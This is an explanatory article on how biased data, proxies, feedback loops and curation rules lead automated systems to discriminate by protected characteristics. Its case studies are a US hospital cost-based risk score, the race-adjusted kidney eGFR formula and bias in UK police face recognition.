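# How biased data and curation rules discriminate by sex, race, religion and other protected characteristics

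## Protected characteristics, biased data and the measures of unfairness

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when an automated system treats people worse because of their sex, race, religion, disability or another trait that the law protects. Public bodies and companies use automated systems to pick benefit claims for investigation, rank job applicants, decide which patients get extra care and match faces to photographs. Software also curates content, which means choosing what to show, promote, hide or remove. It selects the adverts and posts that each person sees online, and the texts used to train language models (programs that learn to write from a very large body of text). A system can discriminate in any of these settings without being instructed to, and without any record of who belongs to which group.

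### What the law protects

A protected characteristic is a trait that a law forbids as a basis for unequal treatment in specified areas of life. The United Kingdom's *Equality Act 2010* lists nine: sex, race, age, disability, religion or belief, sexual orientation, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and being married or in a civil partnership. Race includes colour, nationality and ethnic or national origins, and religion includes having no religion. The Act covers work, education, premises, associations, and services and public functions.

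Other laws list different characteristics. *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, lists race, sex (which extends to sexual orientation), religion, disability and place of birth for the United States. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, quotes a longer list from the European Convention on Human Rights. That list includes language and property, which the British Act leaves out, and ends with "other status", so it can cover characteristics it doesn't name.

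Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, as when an employer sets its software to reject women. US law calls the intentional form disparate treatment.

Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. A rule against hiring anyone who lives far from the office doesn't mention race, but it may exclude most applicants of one ethnic group. The nearest US concept is disparate impact, though American and European courts test the justification differently. Zuiderveen Borgesius thinks that when decisions are automated, indirect discrimination is probably more often accidental than deliberate.

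The law deals poorly with discrimination based on a combination of characteristics. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) describes American lawsuits that Black women lost because they could not show sex discrimination, which would have had to affect white women too, or race discrimination, which would have had to affect Black men too. The British Act's section on combinations of two characteristics was still not in force in April 2026.

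Someone refused a loan by a bank's website cannot tell from that one refusal whether the bank refuses women more often than men, but a claim of indirect discrimination usually needs statistics about the whole group. This is why there is interest in audits, in which a system's owner or outsiders test its outputs for differences between groups.

### How a model learns from examples

Suppose a benefits office wants to find claims that contain errors. Its staff gather old files and record features of each, such as income, rent and household size, and whether an investigator found an error. Whether an error was found is the label, which the model will learn to predict.

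A typical learning algorithm begins with a rough formula that gives every feature a weight. It applies the formula to the old files, compares the results with the labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce the mismatch, repeating these steps until further changes bring no improvement. The finished formula, called the model, gives each new claim a risk score. The office sets a threshold and flags any claim that scores above it for investigation. With a higher threshold, the office flags fewer correct claims but misses more errors.

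Nothing in this procedure tests whether the labels are true, let alone just. A model that reproduces them well counts as accurate.

### Ways the data goes wrong

"Biased data" covers several faults, and fixing one may do nothing for another. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, illustrate this with two imaginary engineers. One has a smile detector that misses more women's smiles than men's, and she improves it by adding pictures of women. The other has a model that rates women as unsuitable for jobs. Adding more women to his data doesn't help, because his labels are ratings by human assessors and the new ratings carry the same prejudice as the old ones.

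**Too few examples.** The smile detector suffered from a shortage of examples, and so did classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.2 million pictures. About 45% of the pictures came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. The classifiers did worse on categories such as "bridegroom" when the photographs came from Pakistan or India. Having few examples of a group does harm mainly when that group differs in a way that matters to the task. *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022) found that shrinking one group from half of the data to 10% and then to 1% did not by itself make the models unfair. Equal numbers do not guarantee a good fit either. Levels of HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to monitor diabetes, differ in complex ways between ethnic groups and between the sexes, so a single formula may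 not suit any group well.

**Labels that record past prejudice.** In the 1980s a British medical school had more applicants than it could sift by hand, so it built a program based on its earlier admission decisions. The program marked down women and people with an immigrant background. According to Zuiderveen Borgesius, this reproduced the staff's existing discrimination and introduced no new bias. Wrong labels do not always hurt the weaker group. In the fraud experiments, false labels caused harm when they raised a group's base rate, the share of the group that has the predicted outcome according to the data, but models tended to become fairer when false labels evened out the base rates.

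**A label can be a poor proxy for what it is meant to measure.** An employer has no direct measure of a "good employee", so it may use "rarely late" instead. If immigrants on average live further out and depend on unreliable buses, this label puts them at a disadvantage however well they work. Police models use arrests as a proxy for crimes, but a more heavily policed group has more arrests for the same conduct. In medicine, "diagnosed with the condition" is a poor proxy for "has the condition" where doctors miss it more often in women. Features can be poor proxies too. Mitchell and colleagues observe that credit records that count only loans from formal banks understate how reliably people repaid in communities that lent to each other informally.

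**Annotators' prejudices.** Where no record of the outcome exists, developers hire people to label the data by judgment, for example by grading essays or flagging abusive comments. Annotators bring their own expectations about dialect, names and faces to this work. If graders mark essays down because they dislike the phrasing of one social group, a model trained on those grades will learn to do the same, and its lower scores will look like measurements of essay quality.

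**Outcomes seen only for people already selected.** A lender finds out whether someone repays only after granting the loan, and a court finds out whether a defendant reoffends before trial only after releasing him. Researchers call these outcomes selective labels. A model's builders can fill the gap in the court data by extrapolating from released defendants to quite different people whom judges never released, or by assuming that the judges were right and all those people would have reoffended. Mitchell and colleagues consider such assumptions convenient for modelling but unlikely to hold. The same gap affects tests of the finished model. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that existing loan records can reveal a model's errors only for people who got loans.

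Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that equal treatment among accepted people does not establish equal treatment among applicants. For example, a fairness test might compare the chance that creditworthy people in two groups get a loan. Among people who hold a loan, that chance is 100% in both groups by definition, so the measured gap is zero however many creditworthy applicants the lender turned away.

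A lender can fill the hole with predictions of what the rejected would have done, but the predictions bring their own distortion. When the lender compares how creditworthy two groups are, the measured gap is off by

r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀

where r is the share of a group that the lender rejects and ε is the average error of the predictions about those rejected people. Say the lender rejects half of one group and a fifth of the other, and the predictions understate repayment by 10 percentage points in both. The first group's figure drops by 5 points and the second group's by 2. An error of the same size for everyone has made the more often rejected group look 3 points worse by comparison.

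Accurate data can also be troubling. Mitchell and colleagues use "statistical bias" for a mismatch between the data and the world as it is, and "societal bias" for injustice in the world that accurate data reflect. In 2018, women ran 5% of the 500 largest American companies by revenue. Collecting a better sample would not settle whether an image search for "CEO" should return 5% women.

### Why deleting the "sex" column does not help

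The obvious fix is to hide the protected characteristic from the model. Suppose a company has files on 200 equally qualified past applicants, 100 men and 100 women. Its managers invited 60% of the men and 30% of the women to interview. They ignored career gaps, which are more common among the women.

| Past applicants | Number | Invited by managers | Share invited | Model without the "sex" column |
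|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, no career gap | 90 | 54 | 60% | Invites |
| Men, career gap | 10 | 6 | 60% | Rejects |
| Women, no career gap | 40 | 12 | 30% | Invites |
| Women, career gap | 60 | 18 | 30% | Rejects |

The company deletes the "sex" column and trains a model on what is left. Of the 130 people without a gap, managers invited 66, or 51%. Of the 70 people with one, they invited 24, or 34%. If the model invites everyone who had a better than even chance with the managers, it will invite everyone without a gap and reject everyone with one. From the same 200 people, it invites 90 of the men and 40 of the women. The managers favoured men by two to one, and the model's ratio is slightly higher, even though it had no data on sex.

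The career gap is a proxy here, meaning permitted data that carries information about a protected characteristic. Within each sex, the gap made no difference to whom the managers invited, so it predicts their invitations only because it predicts sex. This fits a strict definition from the US Federal Reserve, under which a feature is a proxy only if all its predictive value comes from its link with the group. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) criticises the definition because it depends on the prediction task, so the same feature could be a proxy when predicting one label but not another.

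Most real proxies also carry information that is legitimately useful for the prediction. A postcode may help predict the risk of default but also reveal a good deal about race. Removing it loses some legitimate accuracy, while keeping it can disadvantage a racial group. Removing one feature may not be enough, since several can act together as what researchers call a complex proxy. *Classification* gives the example of browsing history. A visit to Pinterest is only slightly more likely to come from a woman, but a few hundred such signals together identify a user's sex with high accuracy. If sex improves a model's predictions, the model can therefore infer it from browsing history.

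Some drugs work differently in ways that correlate with race, so barring a model from considering race could harm the patients the restriction was meant to protect. An organisation that holds no data on race or sex will also struggle to audit its results for discrimination.

### How a feedback loop grows

The faults described so far lie in data that existed before the model, but a model in use also produces data. Imagine that the benefits office has 1,000 claimants born abroad and 1,000 born in the country, and that exactly 5% of each group have an error in their claim. The office can check 200 people a year, all of them flagged by the model. Because of the office's old habits, the model flags 120 people born abroad and 80 born in the country in the first year. To keep the arithmetic simple, flags within each group are no better than chance at finding errors. Every year the office retrains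 the model on the errors found, and each retraining moves 20 flags to the group in which more errors were found.

| Year | Flags, born abroad | Errors found | Flags, born in the country | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 6 | 80 | 4 |
| 2 | 140 | 7 | 60 | 3 |
| 3 | 160 | 8 | 40 | 2 |
| 4 | 180 | 9 | 20 | 1 |
| 5 | 200 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

By the fifth year, all recorded errors belong to people born abroad, and each year's figures have seemed to confirm the last. Dividing errors by checks would have given an error rate of 5% for both groups through the fourth year. From the fifth year, the office has no new evidence about those born in the country, who are half of its claimants.

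*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models software that tells police where to patrol as an urn with red balls for one district and black balls for another. Each day someone draws a ball and an officer goes to the matching district. The ball then goes back in the urn, along with another of the same colour if the officer found a crime. When both districts have the same crime rate, the mix in the urn settles at a random proportion that depends on the balls it started with, rather than at an even split. When the rates are 10% and 11%, almost all the balls end up being the second district's colour, so almost all patrols go there.

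This happens even though every officer in the model records crime truthfully. Adding crimes that residents report weakens the effect but doesn't end it. Ensign and colleagues propose feeding a discovery back into the model only when it is surprising given the current prediction. Another remedy is to check or accept some people at random, which is slightly less efficient but keeps evidence coming in about everyone. Valdrighi and colleagues build an incentive for such exploration into their lending algorithm.

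### Rules that remove a group's content

Curation can disadvantage a group without any machine learning. A developer who wants to keep pornography out of a training dataset might discard every page that contains the word "lesbian". The rule treats all pages the same, but it removes health advice for lesbians and keeps the equivalent advice for other women. It is a crude example of a pretraining filter, which is a word list or classifier that removes documents before a language model is trained on them. Guardrails, which are models that check another model's prompts or outputs and block what they judge unsafe, can disadvantage a group in the same way. So can a platform's rule that demotes posts on a "sensitive" subject instead of deleting them.

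This is structurally similar to indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule has an uneven effect. Whether it is unlawful depends partly on whether the curation falls within an area of life that the law covers. When a classifier decides what to remove, annotators' prejudices and scarce examples are again sources of bias.

### Counting right and wrong flags

To measure unfairness, an auditor sorts people, posts or documents by what the system did and by what was true. The results below are invented and cover 1,000 benefit claimants from one group.

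| | Claim has an error | Claim is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 130 | 120 | 250 |
| Not flagged | 70 | 680 | 750 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The 120 people in the top row with correct claims are the false positives, and they may face months of needless questions. Several measures each divide this number by a different total, and an auditor compares each result with the figure for another group.

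| Measure | Calculation | Result | What someone who complains of a gap is saying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 200 ÷ 1,000 | 20% | The records make my group look more error-prone than it is |
| False positive rate | 120 ÷ 800 | 15% | People in my group who did nothing wrong run a higher risk of a flag |
| False discovery rate | 120 ÷ 250 | 48% | A flag against someone in my group is more often mistaken |
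| False positive share | 120 ÷ 1,000 | 12% | My group as a whole bears more needless investigations |
| Flag rate, for statistical parity | 250 ÷ 1,000 | 25% | My group gets flagged more, rightly or wrongly |

Statistical parity requires that the same share of people be flagged in every group. If an office flags 25% of one group and 150 out of 1,000 people (15%) in another, it does not meet this condition.

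A flag can also benefit the person flagged, for example when it means a job interview. Complaints then usually come from qualified people the system passed over, and the figure to compare is the false negative rate, which here is 70 ÷ 200, or 35%.

People can reach opposite verdicts about the same system by choosing different measures of unfairness. The best-known dispute is over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica found a gap in false positive rates: among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated a higher risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, disputed that this made the program unfair. Another standard is that a given score should mean the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. When reoffending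 rates differ between groups, an imperfect score cannot in general meet this standard and also have equal false positive rates.

Statistical parity is practical because it requires only a count of flags, not data on outcomes. All the other measures depend on the label, so if investigators overlook errors in one group or invent them in another, the false positive rate will be wrong too. But parity doesn't take into account whom the system picks. *Classification* describes a hypothetical firm that hires the same share of two groups but chooses carefully in one and carelessly in the other. The people hired carelessly do worse, which gives the second group a bad record that later serves as training data. Opposite biases can also cancel out. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes models that favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another,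 so that the totals are equal.

Every measure is less reliable for small groups. If an audit includes only ten disabled women over 60 with correct claims, one extra flag raises their false positive rate by 10 percentage points. Ferrara argues that comparing such figures with a fixed limit raises false alarms about small groups and misses real gaps in large ones. Ferrara proposes statistical tests that adapt to the size of the group. Below a certain size, these tests are inconclusive because there is too little data to show a difference even if one exists.

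## A hospital programme that used cost as a measure of illness

Many American hospitals run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex health needs dedicated nurses to coordinate their treatment and extra primary care appointments. The places are expensive, so hospitals rely on commercial software to find the patients who should get them. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which became the best-known demonstration of the effects of a badly chosen label, examined one of the most widely used tools. The researchers had the tool's inputs, scores and label, as well as the patients' later medical records, whereas outsiders rarely see more than a commercial system's outputs.

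### What the score predicted

Hospitals assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from the programme, so they choose patients by predicting their needs. The tool used one year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but excluding race. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year.

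Using cost to measure illness seemed reasonable. Health has no single agreed measure, while insurers already hold precise records of spending. Sicker people generally need and receive more care, and hospitals run these programmes partly to save money. The choice was also normal in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

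At the hospital in the study, the software automatically identified patients for enrolment if their risk was above the 97th percentile. For those above the 55th percentile, it prompted the patient's doctor to consider enrolling them.

### Equal scores, unequal illness

The researchers used records from 2013 to 2015 to compare 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients, all insured. At each score level, they counted the chronic conditions that patients in each group had. If the score measured need, patients with equal scores should have been about equally ill.

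At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, anaemia and kidney failure than white patients with the same score. The gap in diabetes severity alone implied a 30% difference in death rates.

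Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction to see how this affected places on the programme. They took the white patient just above the threshold and the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the two patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified for the programme rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

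The software gave Black patients well short of the share of places their health needs warranted, but it would have appeared to favour them in a test of statistical parity, which compares only the proportion of each group selected. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those automatically identified, but they were also sicker, with an average of 1.9 active conditions against 1.2 for white patients.

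### An accurate forecast of the wrong thing

The researchers tested for calibration, the standard from the COMPAS dispute under which a given score should mean the same thing whatever a person's race. The tool roughly met this standard when they compared its scores with the next year's costs. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The tool failed the same test when they used the number of chronic conditions instead of cost. A developer who checked only whether the predictions came true would have compared them with cost, since that was the label, and found nothing wrong.

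Both results are possible because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Suppose, to simplify, that each condition leads to $2,000 of care a year for a white patient and $1,600 for a Black patient. A white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five would then both be correctly forecast to cost $8,000. If the programme admits everyone at $8,000 or above, a white patient with four conditions gets in, but a Black patient with four, correctly forecast at $6,400, does not. More data or a better learning algorithm would only reproduce this pattern more exactly.

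Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of cover cannot explain the lower spending on Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues cite earlier research on two sets of causes. Poorer patients struggle with transport, child care and time off work. Race can also affect care directly, through doctors' perceptions of Black patients and Black patients' distrust of the health system. In one randomised trial, Black patients took up more preventive care when they saw a Black doctor. Black patients in the study had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

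Doctors had the final say over many enrolments, but they corrected little of the score's bias. Of the patients who joined, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled the same share of each score band but picked patients at random within it, 18.3% would have been Black. If it had picked the patients with the worst predicted health within each band, the figure would have been 26.9%.

### Changing the label

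The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data, again without race, and changed only the label. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
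| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of cost made it somewhat worse at finding expensive patients and somewhat better at finding ill ones. The change also nearly doubled the share of Black patients. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the larger rise, to 46.5%, to a change of label, but that figure came from the swapping exercise, which used the illnesses patients turned out to have, information that is not available when a model makes its predictions.

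The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced future cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They didn't change the inputs or the training process, and they needed no special fairness technique such as the reweighting of records that Amsterdam later tried on a welfare-fraud model. The 84% reduction was found on the manufacturer's data, and at the time of publication the improved predictor was still only planned for a future version.

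The problem extended beyond one company's customers. Singh and Natesan Ramamurthy (2019), in *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, trained care-management models on a nationally representative survey and found the same bias in them.

Medical labels can also be biased. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model trained to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed diabetes. Some groups see doctors less often, so more of their diabetes goes unrecorded. The model understated risk for everyone, but especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, even though race was among its inputs. Counts of chronic conditions also depend on diagnosis, so a model trained on them may still miss illness in people who seldom see a doctor.

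In 2025, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested AEquity, a tool for comparing candidate labels before anyone builds a full model, on the cost example. AEquity could identify the label that minimised the bias using 1,024 patient records, 3% of those available. A hospital could therefore run such a check on a small sample of records, but it would need to include a better label among the candidates.

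### A kidney formula that used race openly

The care-management tool made Black patients look healthier than they were, even though it did not use race as an input. A standard formula for kidney function, which did use race, had the same effect.

Healthy kidneys clear a waste product called creatinine from the blood. Doctors enter a patient's creatinine level, age and sex into a formula to get the estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR. A low eGFR means poor kidney function. Some studies had found higher creatinine in people who identified as Black. Laboratories therefore reported two eGFR values, the higher one for Black patients, Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund told HCPLive.

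The adjustment mattered most at an eGFR of 20, the level at which a patient not yet on dialysis can begin to build up waiting time for a transplant. If two patients have the same creatinine, age and sex, but the formula gives 18 for the white patient and 21 for the Black patient, only the white patient can begin to build up time. Anyone who read the formula could see this unequal treatment, because the adjustment for race was written into it.

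The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets US transplant policy, prohibited race-based formulas from July 2022. The ban did not restore waiting time that people had already lost, but a second policy took effect on 5 January 2023, according to OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive eGFR Calculations*. Transplant programmes had to search their lists for Black candidates whose eGFR had been above 20 under the old formula but would have been 20 or below without the race term. The network then backdated each candidate's waiting time to the date of that test.

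Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* reports that over 21,000 candidates had their waiting time changed, with an average gain of 1.7 years. The figures come from a 2026 study by Khazanchi and colleagues, who compared transplant rates before and after the policy. The policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. The study was not randomised, so other changes over the same years may have contributed. Garimella told HCPLive that the gain had not reduced transplants for other groups, but that getting onto the list remained the main obstacle.

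The choice of replacement formula also matters. Ku, a researcher quoted in UCSF's *For Black patients, nixing ‘race adjustment’ may improve kidney transplant odds*, found that a race-free formula using creatinine alone might do the most to narrow the racial gap in waiting time before dialysis. A newer formula that adds a second blood marker, cystatin C, still left a difference by race.

### Whether race belongs in a clinical formula

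Some researchers think medicine is too quick to remove race from risk assessments. In *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), the economist Charles Manski argues that leaving out a variable that improves prediction can harm patients, because doctors then choose treatments using worse information. On this view, those who want race removed should show that the social benefit outweighs the harm to care.

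There is evidence that leaving race out of a risk score can harm Black patients. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024) tested a score that relied partly on family history, which records understate more often for Black people. Without race, the score underpredicted their risk. Black participants made up 66.1% of the half rated at higher risk when the score ignored race, and 74.4% when it adjusted for race.

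Opponents of race adjustment fear the reverse effect, in which the adjustment moves Black patients into lower risk categories and they miss out on screening or treatment. The kidney formula did this. The two examples are compatible because the race terms served different purposes. One corrected for worse records, while the term in the kidney formula assumed that the same blood test result meant healthier kidneys in a Black patient. Any error in that assumption harmed people waiting for a transplant.

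The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a later guide by Obermeyer and co-authors, treats the choice of label, the outcome an algorithm is trained to predict, as the first concern. Including race as an input may help an algorithm that predicts the right outcome, but one that predicts a biased proxy will be biased whichever inputs its developers choose. Adding race to the care-management tool would not have fixed its bias, because its cost forecasts were already roughly accurate for both Black and white patients.

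### US rules on discrimination by health software

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* presents the cost algorithm as a lawful system that had broken no regulator's rule. This is debatable because a Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) regulation still in force in 2019 barred recipients of federal money from using methods that had a discriminatory effect, whatever their purpose. The regulation was issued under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin. However, patients could not sue over such effects because the Supreme Court had ruled out private claims in 2001.

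HHS repealed that part of the regulation in July 2026 without first seeking public comment (LeadingAge, 2026). The repeal is part of a wider federal campaign against disparate-impact liability. HHS says it will still treat statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. Intent would be hard to prove against a hospital whose software excluded race and predicted cost accurately for everyone.

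Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in federally funded health programmes. In 2024 HHS applied it to "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers paper triage flowcharts as well as software, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*. Since 1 May 2025, hospitals and insurers have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure a protected characteristic and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

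The duty to identify tools fits the kidney formula better than the care-management score. The duty would cover the score only because its inputs included age and sex, and checking the inputs would not lead a hospital to question the use of cost as the label.

The rule on decision tools was still in force in mid-2026. A federal court struck down the 2024 regulation's gender-identity provisions in October 2025, but HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) confirms that the rest remains in effect. It is less clear how far the rule covers unintended racial disparities. Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, and the July announcement did not mention decision tools.

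Hospitals may also find it harder to learn what their software predicts. From January 2025, makers of federally certified health-record software had to disclose 31 facts about any predictive tool they supplied, including the data it learned from and how well it performed. HHS dropped that requirement in October 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026).

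## Face recognition that errs more often on some faces

Face recognition software predicts whether two photographs show the same person, and it makes more mistakes for some groups than for others. This differs from the problem with the hospital software, which made accurate forecasts of the wrong thing. British police run about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the system. The database holds some 19 million photographs of people whom police have detained. A mistaken match can make someone with no connection to a crime a suspect.

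### How a photograph becomes a list of suspects

Police start with an image of an unknown person, often from CCTV, a phone or a doorbell camera. The software locates the face, and a neural network converts it into a list of numbers, typically a few hundred. Developers train the network on many photographs of many people, adjusting it until pictures of the same person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones.

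The software then compares the new list with the list for every photograph in the database, known as the gallery, and gives each pair a similarity score. Photographs that score above a threshold count as possible matches, and an officer looks through them. If the unknown person is in the gallery, a lower threshold makes the search more likely to find them. If they are not, every possible match is the wrong person, and a lower threshold returns more of them.

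A network learns the differences between the people in its training photographs. If few of them are Black women, it may not learn what distinguishes one Black woman from another, and their lists of numbers come out too similar. Even a small increase in the average score between strangers can greatly increase false matches, because only the highest scores produce them. Suppose that scores between strangers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that the average is 0.4 in one group and 0.5 in another. With a threshold of 0.8 for both groups, about 3 in 100,000 pairs of strangers match in the first group and about 135 in 100,000 in the second, a rate more than 40 times as high.

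### The first audits

In *Gender Shades* (2018), the audit that made unequal errors on faces widely known, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that classifies a face as male or female. Such software does not identify people by comparing their faces with other photographs. They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, grouped them by skin tone and sex, and ran them through products from IBM, Microsoft and Face++. Depending on the product, error rates were 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

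The vendors released new versions, which Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. Amazon's product, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women.

In 2019, Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs for *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*. When the algorithms compared one photograph with another, false matches were often ten to a hundred times as common in some groups as in others. Rates were generally highest for African and East Asian faces and lowest for Eastern European ones. Several algorithms developed in China did not have high rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data was part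 of the cause. Some algorithms that searched a gallery of photographs for a match had no detectable gap between groups, so unequal errors are not inevitable.

CaraComp's article *Facial recognition technology* (2026) cites research that found that even the top-performing system as of March 2025 produced false matches 358 times as often for women over 65 from West Africa as for men between 35 and 50 from Eastern Europe. CaraComp sells face-comparison software.

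### Testing the British police system

The Home Office commissioned a test of the Cognitec face recognition software used in the Police National Database and published the results in December 2025. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, describes the test. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. It also built a gallery of about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of men and women from Asian, Black and white ethnic groups.

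When a volunteer's photograph was in the gallery and there was no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, so it handled good photographs almost perfectly for every group. Error rates differed between groups in another 3,914 searches, for which the laboratory had removed the volunteer's own photograph from the gallery. At a threshold of 0.8, the software returned at least one wrong person in 0.04% of these searches for white volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. It also varied by age, from 5.2% for people in their twenties to 0.1% for those over 41.

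These estimates are imprecise because only 60 Black women took part. The true error rate for Black women could plausibly be from 5% to 15%, still far above the 0.1% for white women.

The laboratory repeated its analysis at five thresholds.

| Threshold | People in the gallery found | Black men in the gallery found | False matches, everyone | False matches, Black women | False matches, white men |
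|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 83.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 95.3% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 98.9% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 8.4% |

The Home Office and the police have refused to disclose the threshold they use, but the Home Office says that at the police setting, the software finds a person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the gallery. In the laboratory's results, the software reached that rate at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower.

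### Ten thousand searches for people who are not in the gallery

Suppose police run 10,000 searches at a threshold of 0.8 for each group below, and none of the people they are looking for is in the gallery.

| Person in the search photograph | False-match rate | Searches that return a wrong person |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.0% | Fewer than 5 |
| White women | 0.1% | 10 |
| Black men | 0.4% | 40 |
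| Asian women | 3.0% | 300 |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 530 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 990 |

Police search for far more white men than Black women. If 10,000 searches followed the arrest figures the laboratory cites, about 8,250 would be for white people and 1,750 for Asian or Black people. About 55 searches would return a wrong person. All but one or two of those would be searches for Asian or Black people, including 38 for Asian men.

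A false match harms someone in the gallery, not the person in the search photograph. The two look similar and are usually of the same ethnicity and sex. The person harmed may never have been convicted of anything, since police photograph people when they detain them.

Real error rates may differ from these. The national gallery is about 100 times the size of the test gallery, so it is more likely to contain a stranger who looks similar, and CCTV stills are often much poorer than the test photographs. But Black women probably make up a far smaller share of the national gallery than the sixth they made up in the test, so proportionally fewer of its faces would resemble a Black woman being searched for.

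### The higher threshold that police withdrew

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold for possible matches, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the order a month later after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, bases this account on the council's documents. The higher threshold cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%.

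That is a much steeper fall than the laboratory's results suggest. In the test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about 7 in every 100 correct matches. Poor CCTV images may get low scores even for the right person, in which case the higher threshold discarded many useful leads. Or many of the lost leads may have pointed to the wrong person. The council's figures count possible matches, whether or not they were correct, so they don't show how many useful leads the police lost.

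Police argue that the tool identifies dangerous people quickly. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which face search typically cut the time needed to identify someone from about fourteen days to minutes. The same force used it to arrest Craig Walters within 48 hours of his attack on a woman he had followed off a bus. He received a life sentence. Chief Constable Amanda Blakeman, who leads the police chiefs' work on the database, told DESIblitz that they returned to the original threshold to "best protect the public from those who could cause harm". Police also say they treat a match as a lead that officers must check against other evidence.

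Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights and that false matches also waste police resources. Even the APCC, the association of elected police and crime commissioners, concluded that the technology had gone into use "without adequate safeguards in place".

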